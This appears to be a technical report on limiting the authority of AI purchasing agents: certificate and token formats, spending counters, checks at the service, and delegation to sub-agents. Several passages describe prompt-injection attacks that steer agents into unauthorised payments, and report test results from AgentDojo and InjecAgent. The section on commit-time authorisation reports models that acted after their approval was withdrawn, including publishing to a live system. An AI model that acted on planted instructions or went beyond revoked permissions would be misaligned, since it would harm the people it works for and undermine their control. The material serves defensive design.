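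### Limits that unfamiliar software ignores

X.509 allows an issuer to mark an extension as critical or non-critical. Software that doesn't recognise an extension must reject the certificate if the extension is critical, but may ignore the extension if it is non-critical. Sharif requires AgentIdentity to be non-critical.

Suppose A gives a new agent a certificate that lists only `read_data`, and the agent connects to a server that B installed years ago. The server checks the issuer's signature, the dates and whether anyone has revoked the certificate, but skips AgentIdentity because it doesn't recognise it. It therefore treats the agent as ordinary software with a valid certificate from A and lets it do whatever A's account allows, including placing orders. No error message appears, so A may go on believing that its limit is in force.

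Sharif made AgentIdentity non-critical so that existing software would still accept the certificates. If it were critical, every server and gateway that had not been updated would reject the agent. Hood accepts this drawback and marks the permission list as critical. This is better for containment, because an agent can't do damage if it can't connect. But it may also tempt an operator who needs the agent working soon to issue a plain certificate with no permission list, since Hood's design allows certificates with and without the list to be used together.

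*AI Agent Identity Certificate (AIC) Extension for X.509 v3* (Wei, 2026) also uses a non-critical extension, but tells operators who depend on it to configure their servers to require it. That solves the problem on B's side if B configures every server the agent can reach, but A has no way to make B do so.

Sharif's draft contains a partial safeguard. It recommends that the issuer enter "agent identity" in the certificate's standard purpose field. Software that enforces this field will refuse the certificate for an ordinary login unless the issuer has listed that purpose as well. But an issuer that wants the agent to work with existing servers has to list ordinary login too, and those servers can then accept the certificate without checking the limits.

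A numbering mistake makes matters worse. Software recognises an extension by its number, but Sharif gives AgentIdentity one number in its definition and another in his later list of assigned numbers. If A's issuer uses one and B's software looks for the other, B's software will ignore the extension as unknown, even though both sides followed the draft.

Sharif's other questionable choice is to treat an agent with an empty capability list as unrestricted up to its trust level. Sharif recommends against issuing empty lists in production but does not forbid them. A faulty program also produces an empty list when it fails to load an agent's permissions. At level 3, that fault would create an agent that can make any payment or purchase. It would be much safer if an empty list permitted nothing.

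The draft isn't consistent about this either. It also requires the relying party to check that at least one listed capability covers each action, and no action can pass that check if the list is empty. Developers working from the same text could therefore build software that treats an empty list as allowing everything or as allowing nothing. Empty lists also cause a problem when an agent passes authority to a second agent. The second agent's list has to be a subset of the first's, and an empty list is a subset of any list. A program that checked only this would let an agent that may only read create one that may also make payments, provided that the first agent's trust level was 3.

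Wei avoids this by requiring at least one capability. B could get the same protection by rejecting any certificate with an empty list.

### Separating permission from identity

*An Internet Attribute Certificate Profile for Authorization* (Farrell, Housley and Turner, 2010) argues for keeping permissions out of identity certificates. It describes a separate attribute certificate, which has an issuer's signature but no public key. The attribute certificate refers to the holder's identity certificate and states something about the holder, such as a role or a security clearance. The paper compares the identity certificate to a passport and the attribute certificate to an entry visa, which usually comes from a different authority and doesn't last as long.

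They give two reasons for the separation. Permissions often change sooner than the link between a name and a key, so a certificate that contains both has to be replaced whenever the permissions change. The issuer of the identity certificate also usually has no authority over permissions and has to get them from somebody else. In A's case, the identity system knows which key belongs to the purchasing agent, while the purchasing department decides how much it may spend. If the department cuts the total from €10,000 to €5,000, it can issue a new permission without changing the identity certificate.

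The first reason is weaker for agents than it was in 2010. Farrell and colleagues were considering identity certificates that last for months and permissions that last for hours. SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default, so adding a permission that is valid for an hour would hardly shorten their lifetime. The second reason still holds, because a SPIRE server can determine which process is running but not what the purchasing department wants it to buy.

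Farrell and colleagues recommend linking the two documents through the identity certificate's issuer and serial number. With short-lived identity certificates, that link would break every hour, because each renewed certificate has a new serial number. Farrell and colleagues also permit linking by name, so A could use the agent's SPIFFE name, which stays the same.

Attribute certificates can list the servers at which they are valid, and any other honest server must reject them. A could use this to make its permission valid only at B, which none of Sharif's nine fields allows. The standard attributes don't include a spending limit, but A and B could define one. Farrell and colleagues wrote that these certificates had quite limited use on the internet at the time.

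### Permissions with amounts and payees

OAuth traditionally describes what a token permits with a scope, a short name that has the same weakness as `pay`. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a structured description. Their sample permission for a bank transfer gives the amount (€123.50), the payee (Merchant A) and the payee's account number. Using the same format, A's terms might look like this:

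```
{
  "type": "supplier_b_order",
  "actions": ["place_order"],
  "catalogue": "standard",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "max_per_order": 2000,
  "max_total": 10000,
  "max_orders": 10,
  "new_address": "needs_human_approval"
}
```

The token's expiry time sets the one-hour limit. Only `type` and `actions` come from the standard. B would have to define the other fields, add one for passing authority on, and write the software that applies them.

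To get the token, A's agent sends this description to an authorisation server, the OAuth service that issues tokens for B's ordering system. The server checks that it supports the type and that every field is valid for that type. It then asks someone at A for consent or checks a policy that A has already agreed to. If the person or policy allows the request, the server issues a token with these permissions attached, and B's ordering system applies them to each order.

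The authorisation server must refuse a request that contains an unknown type or field. If a developer at A misspells `max_total`, the server returns an error. If it ignored the misspelled field instead, it would issue a token with no maximum total, which is roughly what happens when a server skips a non-critical extension.

An entry in this format can still grant more than its author intended, because every listed action applies to every listed kind of data. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, an entry that lists "read" and "write" together with "contacts" and "photos" grants all four combinations. Letting an agent read contacts and write photos, but nothing else, requires two entries.

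There is also no standard way to tell whether one permission is narrower than another. Software can determine that a €500 limit is narrower than a €2,000 limit only if it is programmed to interpret B's `max_per_order` field. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the comparison to whoever defines each type.

Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that the standard also gives software no way to look up what a type contains, so the parties have to agree on it separately. Zehavi's draft would let clients fetch a description automatically. Until something like that is in use, A's developers have to read B's documentation and repeat the work for each new supplier.

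### Permissions that the user signs

With OAuth, A's agent depends on an authorisation server for its token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes that the user sign the permission directly. The capability token is a signed document that names the agent, the signer and the service it is for, and sets limits such as a budget and an expiry date. The service checks the signature against the user's public key, which it must have registered beforehand.

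They contrast this with an access control list, which a service keeps to record what each user or agent may do. B would have to add an entry for every new agent, even one that exists for ten minutes, whereas an agent with a capability token brings its permission with it.

Their main example is a group of agents that plan a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. The user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and it gives a flight-booking agent $1,500 of that. At first the tokens let the agents only search and hold seats or rooms. After the user approves the whole plan, the coordinator revokes those tokens and issues new ones that let the agents spend exact amounts.

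A could use this two-step arrangement with whichever format it chose. Its purchasing agent could spend the hour reserving stock but could not buy it. A person could then grant a second permission to buy, covering only the orders that looked right. If the agent picked up planted instructions during that hour, at worst it would reserve the wrong bearings.

Although the token names a particular agent, Subramanian and Sengupta let each service decide whether the agent must prove that it controls the matching key. If a service doesn't require that proof, the token is only a bearer credential. Like Lodderstedt and colleagues, they leave it to each field of business to define how to test whether one limit is narrower than another. The paper is a proposal and reports no measurements.

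### Keeping the policy outside the certificate

A certificate can also identify a policy without containing it, for example by holding the policy's hash. B then obtains the policy document, hashes it, and applies its terms if the result matches the hash in the certificate. The agent can carry the document, so B doesn't need to contact anyone. But any change to the policy changes its hash, so the agent then needs a new certificate.

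If the certificate instead holds an address where B can fetch the policy, A can lower a limit immediately without reissuing the certificate. But B can't check orders while A's policy server is down. B also needs A's signature on each policy it fetches and should keep a copy, because otherwise A could change the policy after an order and then claim that the agent never had permission.

Hood's draft is close to the hash version. Its agent identifier is the SHA-256 hash of a permanent record, the Agent Genesis, which names the agent's owner and scope of authority. A relying party can fetch this record from the agent's home server or use a local copy, recompute the hash and check the record's signature. If that fails, it may use the certificate to secure the connection but not as evidence of who governs the agent. The working list of permissions, though, is in the certificate.

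Wei's introduction describes a certificate that itself contains capabilities and constraints, so that gateways can make decisions offline. The abstract seems to describe an outside policy too, since it states that "all capability and policy semantics are defined externally", but the two are mostly compatible because what is defined elsewhere is the meaning of the certificate's entries. Each entry names a scheme (a vocabulary that some company, industry or regulator has defined), a capability within that scheme and, optionally, some parameters. Wei's sample entry uses the scheme `http` and the capability `GET:/api/v1/users`, which allows an agent to read a list of users.

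Wei's design doesn't include a hash of an outside policy, so for A's purposes it is a more expressive version of Sharif's list, with the meanings of its terms defined separately. B's gateway needs a plug-in for each scheme and can work offline only once the right one is installed. The abstract is slightly wrong, because Wei's draft does define some meanings itself. It includes rules for wildcards and three sample constraints, which limit network addresses, simultaneous instances and the time of day.

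A's terms would fit into one of Wei's entries, using a scheme that B defines for orders, with the amounts as parameters. It matters where A puts the amounts, because a gateway must refuse a request if it doesn't recognise the scheme the request needs, but by default it only records a warning and continues if it doesn't recognise a type of constraint. If A wrote a €2,000 limit as a new type of constraint, a gateway that didn't recognise that type could therefore fail to enforce the limit. If A writes the limit as a parameter of the order permission, it reaches the plug-in that decides on the order.

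Wei also requires a signature from the principal. Someone at A signs the agent's identifier, capabilities and constraints, along with the requested lifetime and a reason, and the issuer includes that signature in the certificate. If the issuer adds a capability by mistake, the principal's signature no longer matches and B can reject the certificate. With Sharif's extension, B has to rely on the issuer alone to list the right capabilities.

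The principal can't grant more than they have. In Wei's notation, the effective permission is

P_effective = P_grants ∩ C_agent

where P_grants is what the principal's own certificate allows them to grant, C_agent is what the agent's certificate lists, and ∩ means that an action has to be in both. Suppose a buyer at A may authorise orders of up to €5,000. An agent's limit of €2,000 is acceptable and stays at €2,000. A limit of €8,000 makes the entry invalid, and nobody trims it to €5,000. In Wei's default mode, the issuer makes this comparison once, when it creates the certificate. If A reduces the buyer's authority an hour later, the agent keeps its old permission until the certificate expires, which can take up to a day.

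### What each design costs

| | Actions in the certificate | Separate token | Hash of a policy | Address of a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A changes a limit | New certificate | New token, same certificate | New certificate | Nothing to reissue |
| Size | Grows with the list | Certificate stays small, token grows | 32 bytes with SHA-256, plus the document | A short address |
| Who can read the terms | Every service that receives the certificate | The services that receive the token | Whoever receives the document | Whoever can fetch the policy |
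| Online service needed | None to read the terms | One to issue an OAuth token, none to read a signed one | None if the agent carries the document | One for each fetch |

The disruption caused by a reissue depends mainly on how long certificates last. If A's issuer replaces them automatically every hour, a new limit can go into the next one. Hood allows certificates to last 90 days and requires the issuer to revoke one whenever its permission list has to change, so a small change to an agent's duties would interrupt its connections.

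A's terms take up only a few hundred bytes, but listing the parts that the agent may buy could make the certificate too large. A list of 5,000 part numbers with 12 characters each takes up 60,000 bytes. Wei sets a hard limit of 16 KB for a certificate that an agent presents while opening a connection, because larger ones make some connections fail. Wei also tells relying parties to reject any certificate with more than 256 capabilities. An agent could send a second certificate of up to 128 KB after connecting, but it would be simpler for A to name the catalogue or include a 32-byte hash of the list.

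Putting permissions in the identity certificate reveals the most, because the agent shows the same certificate to everyone. If it contained the terms for B, B's competitors would see them too. Sharif also recommends that issuers submit these certificates to public logs, which help people detect wrongly issued certificates. Anyone reading the logs could then count A's agents and see what each may do. Sharif suggests using generic capability names to reveal less, but they make permissions less precise, which was the problem with `pay`. Wei forbids sensitive data in the certificate.

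A separate token lets A show B only the terms that concern B. B still learns that the agent can spend up to €10,000, and a salesperson might use that information. Subramanian and Sengupta propose that a program outside the agent's model prove to a service that the budget is available, using a signature that can reveal some facts and hide others.

Detailed permissions pose a greater privacy risk to people who use agents for private errands. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a person whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The conditions on that permission would reveal much more about the person than a visit to an airline's website. She also points out that a service can sometimes verify that an agent has authority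 without knowing who gave it, which is hard to do when the same document contains both identity and permissions.

For an order between A and B, a separate token seems best. B can define a permission that its own ordering system can enforce, A can adjust the limits without changing the agent's identity, and nobody else needs to see those limits. The drawback is that A has to learn a new vocabulary for permissions with every supplier.

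### Standing at the IETF

None of the certificate drafts is a standard. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and each version expires after six months. Sharif's draft is marked "Standards Track", but that is only the status Sharif is seeking. In August 2026, the IETF's tracker listed it as an individual submission that was not on any route to publication. Wei's draft is an individual first version, intended to be experimental. Hood submitted his independently, as an informational document. Both Wei and Hood give notice of patent applications, though Hood offers a royalty-free licence.

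According to Flanagan, several sessions at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco covered how to identify agents, including those of the OAuth and workload identity (WIMSE) working groups and an exploratory session on tracing what agents do with delegated authority. It is unclear whether any group has considered adopting one of the certificate drafts. At the July meeting, participants in an exploratory session on agent communication supported forming a new working group but not its proposed scope, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*.

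Attribute certificates and Rich Authorization Requests are more established. Both are Proposed Standards, meaning they passed public review and the IETF approved them. WIMSE is also writing a specification for workload credentials, which had reached the group's last call for comments by July, according to IETF meeting notes.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include employees of Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, proposes applying WIMSE and OAuth to agents instead of defining new protocols. If this approach is widely adopted, agents will probably carry their permissions in tokens and use certificates only for identity. A and B would still have to agree on what `max_total` means, because Rich Authorization Requests leaves the meaning of such fields to whoever defines the type.

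## Conditions and how they are checked when the agent acts

Even when B's software can read every field of a permission, it still has to check whether each condition holds for the order that has just arrived. What B needs for that check depends on the kind of condition.

| What B needs | Conditions of this kind | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The order and the credential | One-hour lifetime, catalogue items, €2,000 per order | B relies on figures the agent supplied |
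| A record of earlier orders | 10 orders, €10,000 in total | Two servers keep separate records |
| Fresh evidence | A human's approval of a new address, an attestation of the agent's software | The evidence is old or belongs to another order |
| A stand-in for something B can't observe | Purpose, such as "only for repairs" | The agent states whatever purpose will pass |

### Checks on a single order

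B can check the lifetime, the catalogue and the €2,000 limit with a clock and its own product list. Any of B's servers can do this alone, even while A is offline.

These checks still need careful programming. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, describes a bug in an early prototype of ScopeGate, his program for checking each action an agent proposes. The prototype let through the special value NaN ("not a number"), because testing whether NaN is greater than the limit returns false. The corrected version accepts only a finite number between zero and the limit. Without the lower bound, an order for minus €5,000 would pass and might even give the agent another €5,000 to spend. B should also calculate the price from its own catalogue and ignore any total that the agent sends.

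For a new delivery address, B needs evidence created after A issued the credential. The approval has to name the address, show when the person gave it and carry a signature that B can trace to someone at A. Without those details, the agent could reuse last month's approval for a different warehouse. An attestation can also become outdated, because A can change the agent's software an hour after the hardware attests to it.

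Purpose is the hardest condition to check. If A allowed orders only for repairs, B would see an order for bearings but not what they were for. In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), the agent must declare an intent with each request, and that intent must be on a list of permitted ones. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that the model supplies the intent, so planted text that makes an agent order bearings for a stranger can also make it declare "repair". The check does stop the agent from using a token issued for one stated purpose while declaring another. A repair number signed by A's maintenance system would be better evidence, because the agent couldn't invent one.

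### Running totals need a shared counter

Suppose B takes orders through a website and through a separate system for large customers, and each keeps its own record of what A's agent has spent. The agent sends five €2,000 orders to each. Each system records five orders totalling €10,000 and accepts them all, so the agent spends €20,000 under a €10,000 limit. A third system with its own record would let it spend another €10,000.

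Every signature in this example is valid. The credential states the limit but doesn't change when the agent spends money, and the agent can present it in two places. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out this gap in AIP, another credential design for agents. AIP tokens carry a budget in dollars, but that figure is only a ceiling for each token, and other software has to add up the spending.

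*Global Coherence* (2026) includes a proof that independent checks can't protect a shared budget. With a budget of 10 and nothing yet spent, two agents may each validly spend 6, for a total of 12. Checking more carefully wouldn't help, because neither agent can see the other's spending. The paper gives two solutions, which are for B's two systems to consult one ledger before accepting an order, or for B to give each system a fixed quota of €5,000. Quotas let each system keep working when the connection between them fails, but the website might refuse an order because it had used up its €5,000 while the other system still had €4,000 left.

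A single counter can also fail if B reads it and updates it in separate steps. If two €2,000 orders arrive together, B may read €8,000 as the amount already spent for both and approve both, bringing the total to €12,000. B therefore has to check the total and reserve the money in one step that no other order can interrupt.

More subtly, a lost message can let workers exceed a shared budget. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a controller has a budget of two payments and gives one to each of two workers. The second worker makes its payment. The first sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the controller assumes that the worker has failed and refunds the payment as unused. The second worker spends the refund, and then the first worker's payment goes through, making three payments from a budget of two.

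Zhu and Wang's solution keeps the money reserved until there is authenticated proof that the payment did or did not happen. If proof never arrives, the money stays locked. Their prototype stayed within its budget through simulated crashes, repeated messages and late payments, but they have not tested it in production. Overruns happen in practice, and *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents involving agents.

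### A certificate with a spending ceiling and a policy hash

The Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol (AESP) splits the terms between a certificate and an outside policy. Wang (2026), in *AESP*, designed it for agents that pay in cryptocurrency on a person's behalf. The owner signs a certificate for each agent with these contents:

- the agent's identifier and public key, and the owner's public key;
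- the agent's capabilities, such as `payment`;
- the most the agent may spend in one transaction without asking, for each currency;
- the SHA-256 hash of the full policy;
- the blockchains the agent may use, a version number, and the start and end dates.

A seller can read the ceiling directly from the certificate. The rest of the terms are in the policy, which AESP's software accepts only if its hash matches the one in the certificate. The software then makes eight checks on each payment:

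1. the amount;
2. the time of day;
3. the recipient;
4. the blockchain;
5. the type of operation;
6. whether this is a first payment that needs a person's review;
7. the balance that would remain;
8. the daily, weekly and monthly totals.

The first five conditions need only the request, the policy and a clock. The others need stored records or a current balance. For the last one, the software checks and reserves the money in a single step.

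A could put its €2,000 limit in the certificate and its €10,000 total in the policy as a daily budget. The listed conditions don't include a limit on the number of payments, so A couldn't set its cap of ten orders. The hash identifies the policy but doesn't include past spending, so B couldn't use it to check how much of the budget was left.

If an agent has several policies, a payment needs to satisfy only one of them. An old policy that allows €5,000 therefore still lets the agent spend that much after the owner adds a policy that allows €2,000, until the owner withdraws the old one. Wang has published the software with 208 tests but has not published measurements of how well it stops unauthorised payments or how much delay it adds.

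### One order from arrival to record

Suppose A's permission token is valid from 10:00 to 11:00. By 10:40 the agent has placed three orders worth €5,400, and it now orders 40 bearings at €45 each, or €1,800 in total, for a warehouse that A has just rented. With the order it sends its certificate, the token and a signed approval of the new address. B's ordering system then does the following:

1. It follows the signature chain. It checks the issuer's signature on the agent's certificate against the trust anchor, then checks the signature on the token. It also confirms that the token names this agent and is meant for B.
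2. It checks proof of possession. The agent must have signed this exact order, including the destination, the time and a random number that B has not seen before.
3. It checks the revocation status of the certificate and the token, for example with a status service.
4. It checks the action. The message would place an order, and the token contains `place_order`.
5. It checks the conditions. The hour isn't over, the bearings are in the catalogue, and €1,800 is below €2,000. This would be the fourth order and bring the total to €7,200. The approval names the new address. B reserves the €1,800.
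6. It applies B's own policy. A's permission doesn't oblige B to sell, and B may refuse because A hasn't paid last month's invoices.
7. It records the result. In one database operation, B saves the order, charges the reserved €1,800 and marks the approval as used.

If B refuses at the sixth step, it can release the €1,800 immediately, because no order went out. If a check can't finish, perhaps because the database that holds the running total is down, B should refuse the order. ScopeGate likewise treats every error as a refusal.

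The record should let B explain its decision later. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide from an industry group, recommends logging the agent, the person or organisation it acted for, the action, the permission used, the policy version, and the decision and the reason for it. It also recommends an identifier that links related events across agents. B should log refusals too, since five failed attempts to use a new address may be the first sign that someone has taken control of A's agent.

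### Where the check has to run

The agent can't skip a check inside B's ordering system, because that system creates the order. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never spend more than €2,000", doesn't give the same protection, because planted text may cause the model to ignore it. A checking tool doesn't either, if the model can choose not to call it.

Popular software for building agents often leaves this check out. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) found that three of four popular agent frameworks had no built-in way to confine an agent's authority, and the fourth had only partial protection. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. By default, they all control which tools an agent can use, but none checks whether a particular amount or recipient is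 allowed. Developers can add that check.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the consequence with a simulated payment system. He gave LangChain a prepared model output requesting that a merchant's payout account be changed to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change. ScopeGate refused the same request because the account wasn't on its list. It also stopped all 48 evasion attempts he prepared, and all 29 unauthorised requests from an attacking model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate requests. The tests were small and run by ScopeGate's developer, but they show that a simple comparison outside the model can stop a request after the model has produced it.

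The list of allowed accounts must also come from outside the model. If A's agent could add to its own list of approved addresses, an attacker could plant text instructing it to add an address and then place the order.

B can't enforce conditions that depend on information only A has, such as a monthly limit across all suppliers. To enforce these, A needs a gateway that checks each outgoing order before signing it. Wang's design, like Jin and colleagues' broker, keeps the signing key away from the agent. A separate process holds the key, the policy and the spending records, so the agent can't edit the policy or the records. Wang states that the policy no longer protects anything if the agent can reach the signing function by another route.

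B can also have routes that bypass the credential check. If its sales staff accept orders by email and A's agent has an email account, the agent can order €50,000 of bearings without presenting a credential. The security proof in *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) assumes that every path to the protected resource goes through the check. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking at every step between systems and again at the final service, in case an earlier gateway missed something.

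### The confused deputy

In the confused deputy problem, someone who lacks permission to do something gets a program that has permission to do it for them. The problem is much older than AI agents. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case of a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory, which also held the billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the computer checked only the compiler's permissions.

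*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a modern equivalent. An employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up with its own administrator rights. The database can prevent this by checking the employee's rights as well as the agent's, if the request identifies both.

That remedy doesn't work when the instruction comes from a document. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a hidden request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment system pays. The attacker never logged in, so the payment system has no attacker account whose rights it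 could check.

A credential that names the exact resource and request leaves an attacker less to redirect. Unlike the name `pay` alone, a permission to pay €640 to a particular supplier's account for a particular invoice cannot be used to pay anyone else. Likewise, the compiler's user could have handed over a permission to write to one specific file. The trick would then have failed, because nobody had given that user permission to write to the billing file.

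The name has to identify what the action will affect. *Beyond Proof of Possession* requires the check to cover the resource that the system reaches after following any aliases and redirections. If A's approval says only "Warehouse 2", an attacker who can edit that entry in B's address book can send the bearings anywhere, so the approval should contain the full address.

Exact naming also requires someone to know the details before the agent reads anything untrustworthy. That works for an invoice A has already approved. But if A wants its agent to find the cheapest bearings, A can't name the product in advance, and a false product description can still steer the agent's choice within the catalogue.

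### AgentCap: a new token for each action

In AgentCap, the agent doesn't hold a permission for the whole hour. Each time it wants to use a tool, it sends the proposed action and its declared intent to a policy engine outside the model. The engine checks that:

- nobody has suspended the agent;
- the tool is in its catalogue;
- the declared intent is on the permitted list;
- sensitive values, such as a payment's recipient, have support from a trusted source;
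- the agent's trust score is high enough;
- the agent has completed any required earlier steps;
- the new permission would not create a forbidden combination with others the agent holds.

If every check passes, the engine signs a token for that action and resource. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. A separate gateway checks the token again before it lets the tool run.

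The check on sensitive values deals most directly with planted instructions. AgentCap records whether each value came from a trusted source, such as the user's request, or an untrusted one, such as the free text of an email. It blocks a payment if the recipient's account number appears only in the email, but allows the payment if the user also gave that number.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo has 949 such tasks in banking, travel and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054.

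| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in completed tasks when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Issuing a token took a median of 0.067 milliseconds and checking it took 0.080, which is negligible next to the seconds a model may spend on its answer. A more serious problem is that some legitimate requests failed because the agent had skipped a required step or used a value without trusted support.

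Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o only aimed to make the agent write something false, which the tool checks don't cover. In others, the policy didn't mark the manipulated value as sensitive, or the planted value arrived through a field that nobody had labelled untrusted.

The results are probably better than a company should expect, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao knew which tasks the agent would have to do when they wrote the policies. They wrote them by hand from the tools and the descriptions of the users' tasks, did not tailor them to particular attacks, and froze them before the tests. A's purchasing department would have to write its policy before knowing what next month's orders will be. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran each test only once.

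AgentCap's trust score starts at 0.8 and loses 30% after each refusal or other anomaly, so three in a row reduce it to 0.27. With the default settings, the agent then loses all its permissions. This would contain an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions, but an attacker who can plant text in a product description might also be able to use it to shut down A's purchasing.

### When permission lapses before the action takes effect

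Suppose B reads A's approval of the new warehouse at 10:40:00, and A withdraws it a second later, before B saves the order. Every check passed, but the order is no longer approved when it takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorisation, checking permission in the same uninterruptible operation that makes the change.

He found 17 published security advisories about approvals in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. In five, the approval stayed valid after a change that should have cancelled it. For example, after a user approved running a script in OpenClaw, its contents could change before it ran. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval didn't cover what the product did. In one case, an approval for a file transfer to one machine also worked for another. The vendors have fixed all 17.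 Thirteen concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in other products.

Santos-Grueiro's rule allows an action only if a single approval meets every condition: the approval is still in force, the facts behind it are still true, any earlier steps are finished, the request exactly matches what the person approved, and nobody has cancelled the task. Otherwise, B could combine parts of different approvals into a permission that nobody gave. Suppose one manager at A approves the first draft of an order, and another approves the second draft but then withdraws that approval. A check that tested each condition separately would let the order through, because the first approval is still in force and the second matches the current draft.

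When A keeps the approvals and B keeps the orders, no single database operation can cover both. A's approval service therefore issues a single-use, short-lived reservation for the exact order, and B uses it up in the same operation that saves the order. A can't recall a reservation once it is issued, so B may still accept the order after A withdraws its approval, for up to the reservation's lifetime plus any difference between the two clocks. A shorter lifetime reduces that risk, but more legitimate orders will fail because their reservations expire first.

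Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice on their own that a permission has been withdrawn. Five models worked on 18 tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through. Their instructions were to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often they completed the task without permission when nothing outside the model stopped them.

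| Model | No signal | Told about the change | Could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider refused some of the requests.)

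The three strongest models almost always respected a change once they were told about it, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked for changes. Even a model that checks every time will miss a permission withdrawn after its last check, so the service has to do the checking.

No unauthorised change went through with the check in place, which follows from the design because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. The more useful finding is that the service refused no valid changes in the runs where nothing had been withdrawn. In a separate coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models lost permission to publish to a live system in 12 runs. Without the check, they published anyway in all 12. With the check, they published to a separately approved test system in 11 runs, as their instructions allowed, and stopped in the other.

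The full exchange between the approval service and the ordering service took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which Santos-Grueiro's own checking program took less than one on average. Competition for the same record was a bigger problem. When 16 processes tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other 15 approvals out of date. B should therefore not tie each approval to the exact running total, because every order would then invalidate the approvals for the others. It can instead deduct the orders from the total one at a time.

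### Keeping human approval rare

Human approval is useful only if the person reads the request, and NIST has warned that people who receive too many requests learn to approve them by reflex. To avoid this, the designs require approval less often. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example, an agent pays small invoices from approved suppliers by itself, and people approve the larger payments. The group also recommends a human check for irreversible actions.

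Under AESP, the agent makes payments within its policy without asking anyone. A payment that fails a check goes to the owner's phone for review. Raising a budget, widening the agent's scope or removing the whole list of permitted recipients requires a fingerprint or face scan. Requiring the most effort for these changes makes sense because carelessly approving a higher budget affects every later payment rather than just one.

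But AESP can still produce a flood of requests. Unless the owner has frozen the agent, every payment that fails a check goes to a person, including those plainly over the limit. Wang gives the example of an attacker who triggers 50 reviews in half an hour, and acknowledges that AESP has no defence against this yet. ScopeGate avoids the problem by refusing outright. A could also limit its agent's requests, for instance to two new addresses an hour, and suspend the agent if it asks for more.

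Attentive people also need to see what they are approving. In two of the advisories Santos-Grueiro collected, the approval screen left out part of the command the product would run. The screen should show the complete order, and the person's signature should cover all of it.

None of this research measures whether people read more carefully when they receive fewer requests. Wang's planned evaluation assumes that the owner responds perfectly. A's terms depend less on that assumption, because a careless approval can unlock a new address but leaves the €10,000 limit in place.

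## Passing limited authority to other agents

Suppose that at 10:30 A's purchasing agent starts a second agent to compare bearing prices and order two samples. If it lends the second agent its own key and token, the second agent can spend the whole €10,000 and B can't tell the two apart. The alternative is attenuation, in which an agent (the parent) passes on authority no wider than its own to another agent (the child, or sub-agent).

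The child agent can do only what the parent's permission and the parent's grant to the child both allow. This intersection covers actions, conditions and validity periods. In the example below, A's agent may look up prices as well as place orders, and the grant to the child is carelessly written in places.

| Term | A's agent holds | The grant states | The child gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Look up prices, place orders | Look up prices, place orders, cancel orders | Look up prices, place orders |
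| Goods | B's catalogue | Bearings | Bearings in B's catalogue |
| Limit per order | €2,000 | €100 | €100 |
| Number of orders | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | €10,000 | Nothing | €10,000 |
| New address | Needs a human's approval | Nothing | Needs a human's approval |
| Validity | 10:00 to 11:00 | 10:30 to 11:30 | 10:30 to 11:00 |
| Passing on | Once | Nothing | Not allowed |

The child agent can't cancel orders because the parent couldn't. If the grant leaves out a condition, the parent's condition still applies, so the child inherits the parent's total limit of €10,000. This is harmless here because the grant limits the child to €200, but it would be harmful if the grant had no smaller limits.

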